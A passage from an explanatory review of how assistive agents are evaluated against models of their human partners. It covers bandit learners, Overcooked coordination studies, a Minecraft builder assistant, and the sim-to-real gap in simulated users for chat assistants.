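In the four-armed bandit, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is about 8.6 for a player who mostly pulls the best arm, largely because some sets of arms have higher rewards than others. With 100,000 runs, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.03. Suppose the results of networks trained in the same way had a standard deviation of 0.5. This is a guess, because nobody has published the figure. The true standard error with one network would then be 0.5, however many test runs it had. Testing ten networks with 10,000 runs each would take the same total number of runs and reduce the standard error to 0.16.

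The significance test in the 2019 paper has 999,990 degrees of freedom because it treats each run as a separate observation. This is appropriate for a claim about those particular networks, but for a claim about the effect of training on a given rule, each rule provides one observation.

### Learners the assistant has not met

A designer who trains an assistant on several learning rules has to test it on others, and these should differ enough from the training rules to give a meaningful test of robustness. The assistants trained for Thompson sampling and for the upper-credible-limit rule did about equally well with most learners, so training on one and testing on the other shows little about robustness. Win-stay-lose-shift and the knowledge-gradient rule with forgetting would be harder tests. It also helps to hold out two sets of rules, one for choosing between designs and one that nobody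 uses until the design is final.

A test for wrong parameters should cover a grid of values instead of a single alternative. Giles and Chan tested every combination of actual and assumed λ on such a grid, which showed that inference failed only near the corners. For bandit learners, the grid could cover ε, the size of the uncertainty bonus and the rate of forgetting. An assistant whose results decline gradually across the grid is safer than one whose results are slightly better in the middle but drop sharply away from it.

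People may also change their rule midway, and an assistant that has become sure of the old rule can be slow to detect the change. Suppose that, in the experiment where the assistant keeps setting up A to see whether the person asks for it again, a win-stay-lose-shift learner goes through 20 trials and asks for A again in half of them. The odds for that rule are now about 16 million to one. If the person then becomes an epsilon-greedy learner, an assistant that assumes a fixed rule needs about 34 more trials on average to return to even odds. An assistant that allowed a 1 per cent chance of a change each day would need about nine trials, because it would never start a day with odds above 99 to 1. A test in which the learner's rule stays fixed would not reveal this difference.

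The last kind of test learner is fitted to human data. The designer should hold back all the data from some people, not just some of each person's games, because the assistant will have no data on a new user. The fitted learner still behaves as people did when the data were collected. If they played alone, it will not stop exploring in response to an assistant's help, as a real person might.

### Cooks who adapt

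Researchers have tried this kind of evaluation most thoroughly in Overcooked, the cooking game that Strouse and colleagues later used. Players don't have to discover what they like in this game, but the agent may still have the wrong model of its partner. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and split the games into two halves. They trained a separate model on each half to imitate human play. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for real people in the test.

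Their baselines match those needed for the bandit. Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or with other trained agents, so they acted as if their partner would behave like them. Another agent trained with the first imitation. A "gold standard" agent trained with the same imitation used in the test, so it corresponds to the matching assistant. The researchers trained each agent from five random starting points and reported the spread in results.

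Agents that had practised only with other agents scored very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the stand-in for people. The agent trained on the first imitation did much better with the stand-in and came closer to the gold standard. A planning program also did well when given an exact model of its test partner, but it got stuck in loops when given the first imitation, even though both imitations came from the same group of players. A small error in the human model therefore did far more harm to the planning program than to the trained agent.

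Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained on human data did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two, but its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers suggest that people learned the other agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated partner could not do. If so, the simulation overestimated the harm from a wrong model, because real partners compensated for some of it.

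Tests with people are also noisy. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that, in early trials, they needed huge samples to learn much from games with real partners. The bandit has the same problem. If total reward varies by 8.6 between runs, detecting a gain of one success with the usual 80 per cent power takes about 1,150 games with the assistant and as many without. Measuring regret takes fewer games, because it removes luck in the rewards and compares each player with the best arm available to them.

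Knott and colleagues borrowed unit tests from software engineering. They listed unusual situations in which the right response is obvious, such as a partner who stands still or a finished soup left on the counter, and measured how often each agent responded correctly. They also computed each agent's average reward with 20 held-out partners, half imitations of people and half hand-designed planners.

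The two measures often gave conflicting results. Starting practice games from situations in recorded human play improved the unit-test scores but left average reward unchanged or lower. Training with a mixture of imitations and planners raised average reward but did not improve the unit-test scores overall. This is probably because, as the researchers say, the held-out partners were the same kind of mixture, so average reward partly measured how closely the test partners resembled the training partners. No agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65 per cent of the tests. A hand-designed planner passed 86 per cent of the tests about unusual situations and 95 per cent of the memory-free tests about unusual partners.

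Bandit problems also have cases where the right action is obvious. If someone drops a layout after one bad day at the start of a long run, the assistant should set it up again at some point. If someone has used every layout for weeks and now asks for the same one 20 days in a row, the assistant should provide it. Passing such tests does not prove that an assistant is robust, and Knott and colleagues say the same of their own tests. But a failed test is easier to interpret than a low average.

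### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, only the person sees the blueprint of the house. The assistant's network learns to predict the person's next action and the finished house. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions before choosing one. Training then adjusts the network towards the choices this search produces.

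The researchers built eight models of the person. Two maximised reward, three imitated recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning. The recordings covered only 18 building sessions by five people. The table compares one model of each kind with real players. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's next actions when they build alone, and lower is better.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
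|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | | 80% |

The model that best predicted single actions built only half as much as people did, probably because its small errors accumulated. A designer who chose a model only by its predictions would have picked this one. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant on each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight, which is the bandit cross-test on a larger scale. Assistants trained on the models that combined imitation with planning did best overall, and those trained on the reward-maximising models did worst.

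Their comparison of training methods shows that an assistant can perform badly because its training failed. Every method used the same imitation model as the partner. Their own method produced an assistant that built 27 per cent of the house. PPO, the method Chan and colleagues had used in the bandit, produced one that built nothing useful, and the best adjusted version reached 7 per cent. Someone who had tried only PPO might have blamed the human model.

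For the main comparison, the researchers used the third model in the table. It needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 179 with the new assistant. This test favours the new assistant, which was trained with the same model, so the study with real people is stronger evidence. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. The order of the conditions varied between participants because people get faster at a house they have built before.

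Participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. So the benefit carried over to real people, at least those with a blueprint in front of them. Sixteen participants are too few to show which kinds of builder it helps less.

### Simulated users of language-model assistants

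The same question arises for chat assistants, because developers increasingly train and test them with language models that play the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Another was the same model after further training on what people had written in real conversations with chatbots. Both received a fixed goal at the start of each conversation, so neither simulated a person who works out their goal while talking.

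In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58 per cent against the original and 57 per cent against the role-play version. The role-play version's scores with its own training partner had kept rising, so a test with that partner alone would have shown an improvement that people did not notice.

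Testing each assistant with the other's simulated users would have exposed the problem without any human participants. The assistant trained with role-playing users did much worse with the model of real users, while the assistant trained with the model of real users also did well with role-playing users. As in the bandit, transfer worked in only one direction. Using a larger model to simulate users improved the assistant only when that model was the model of real users.

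In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated users resemble people by giving 451 people and 31 simulated users the same 165 customer-service tasks. They combined six measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into an index of resemblance from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. The simulated users were too cooperative and too ready to give all their information at once, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

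Suh and colleagues based their simulated user on the approach behind UserLM-8B, which scored only 62.0 on this index. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks and models. But they suggest that the most humanlike simulated user is not necessarily the best one to train with, and that checking how humanlike it is cannot replace testing the finished assistant.

Simulation error can also make the assistant look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from the same benchmark. The simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so these errors can partly cancel in an average. Changing the language model that played the user moved the success rate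 by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, which a single overall score would also have hidden.
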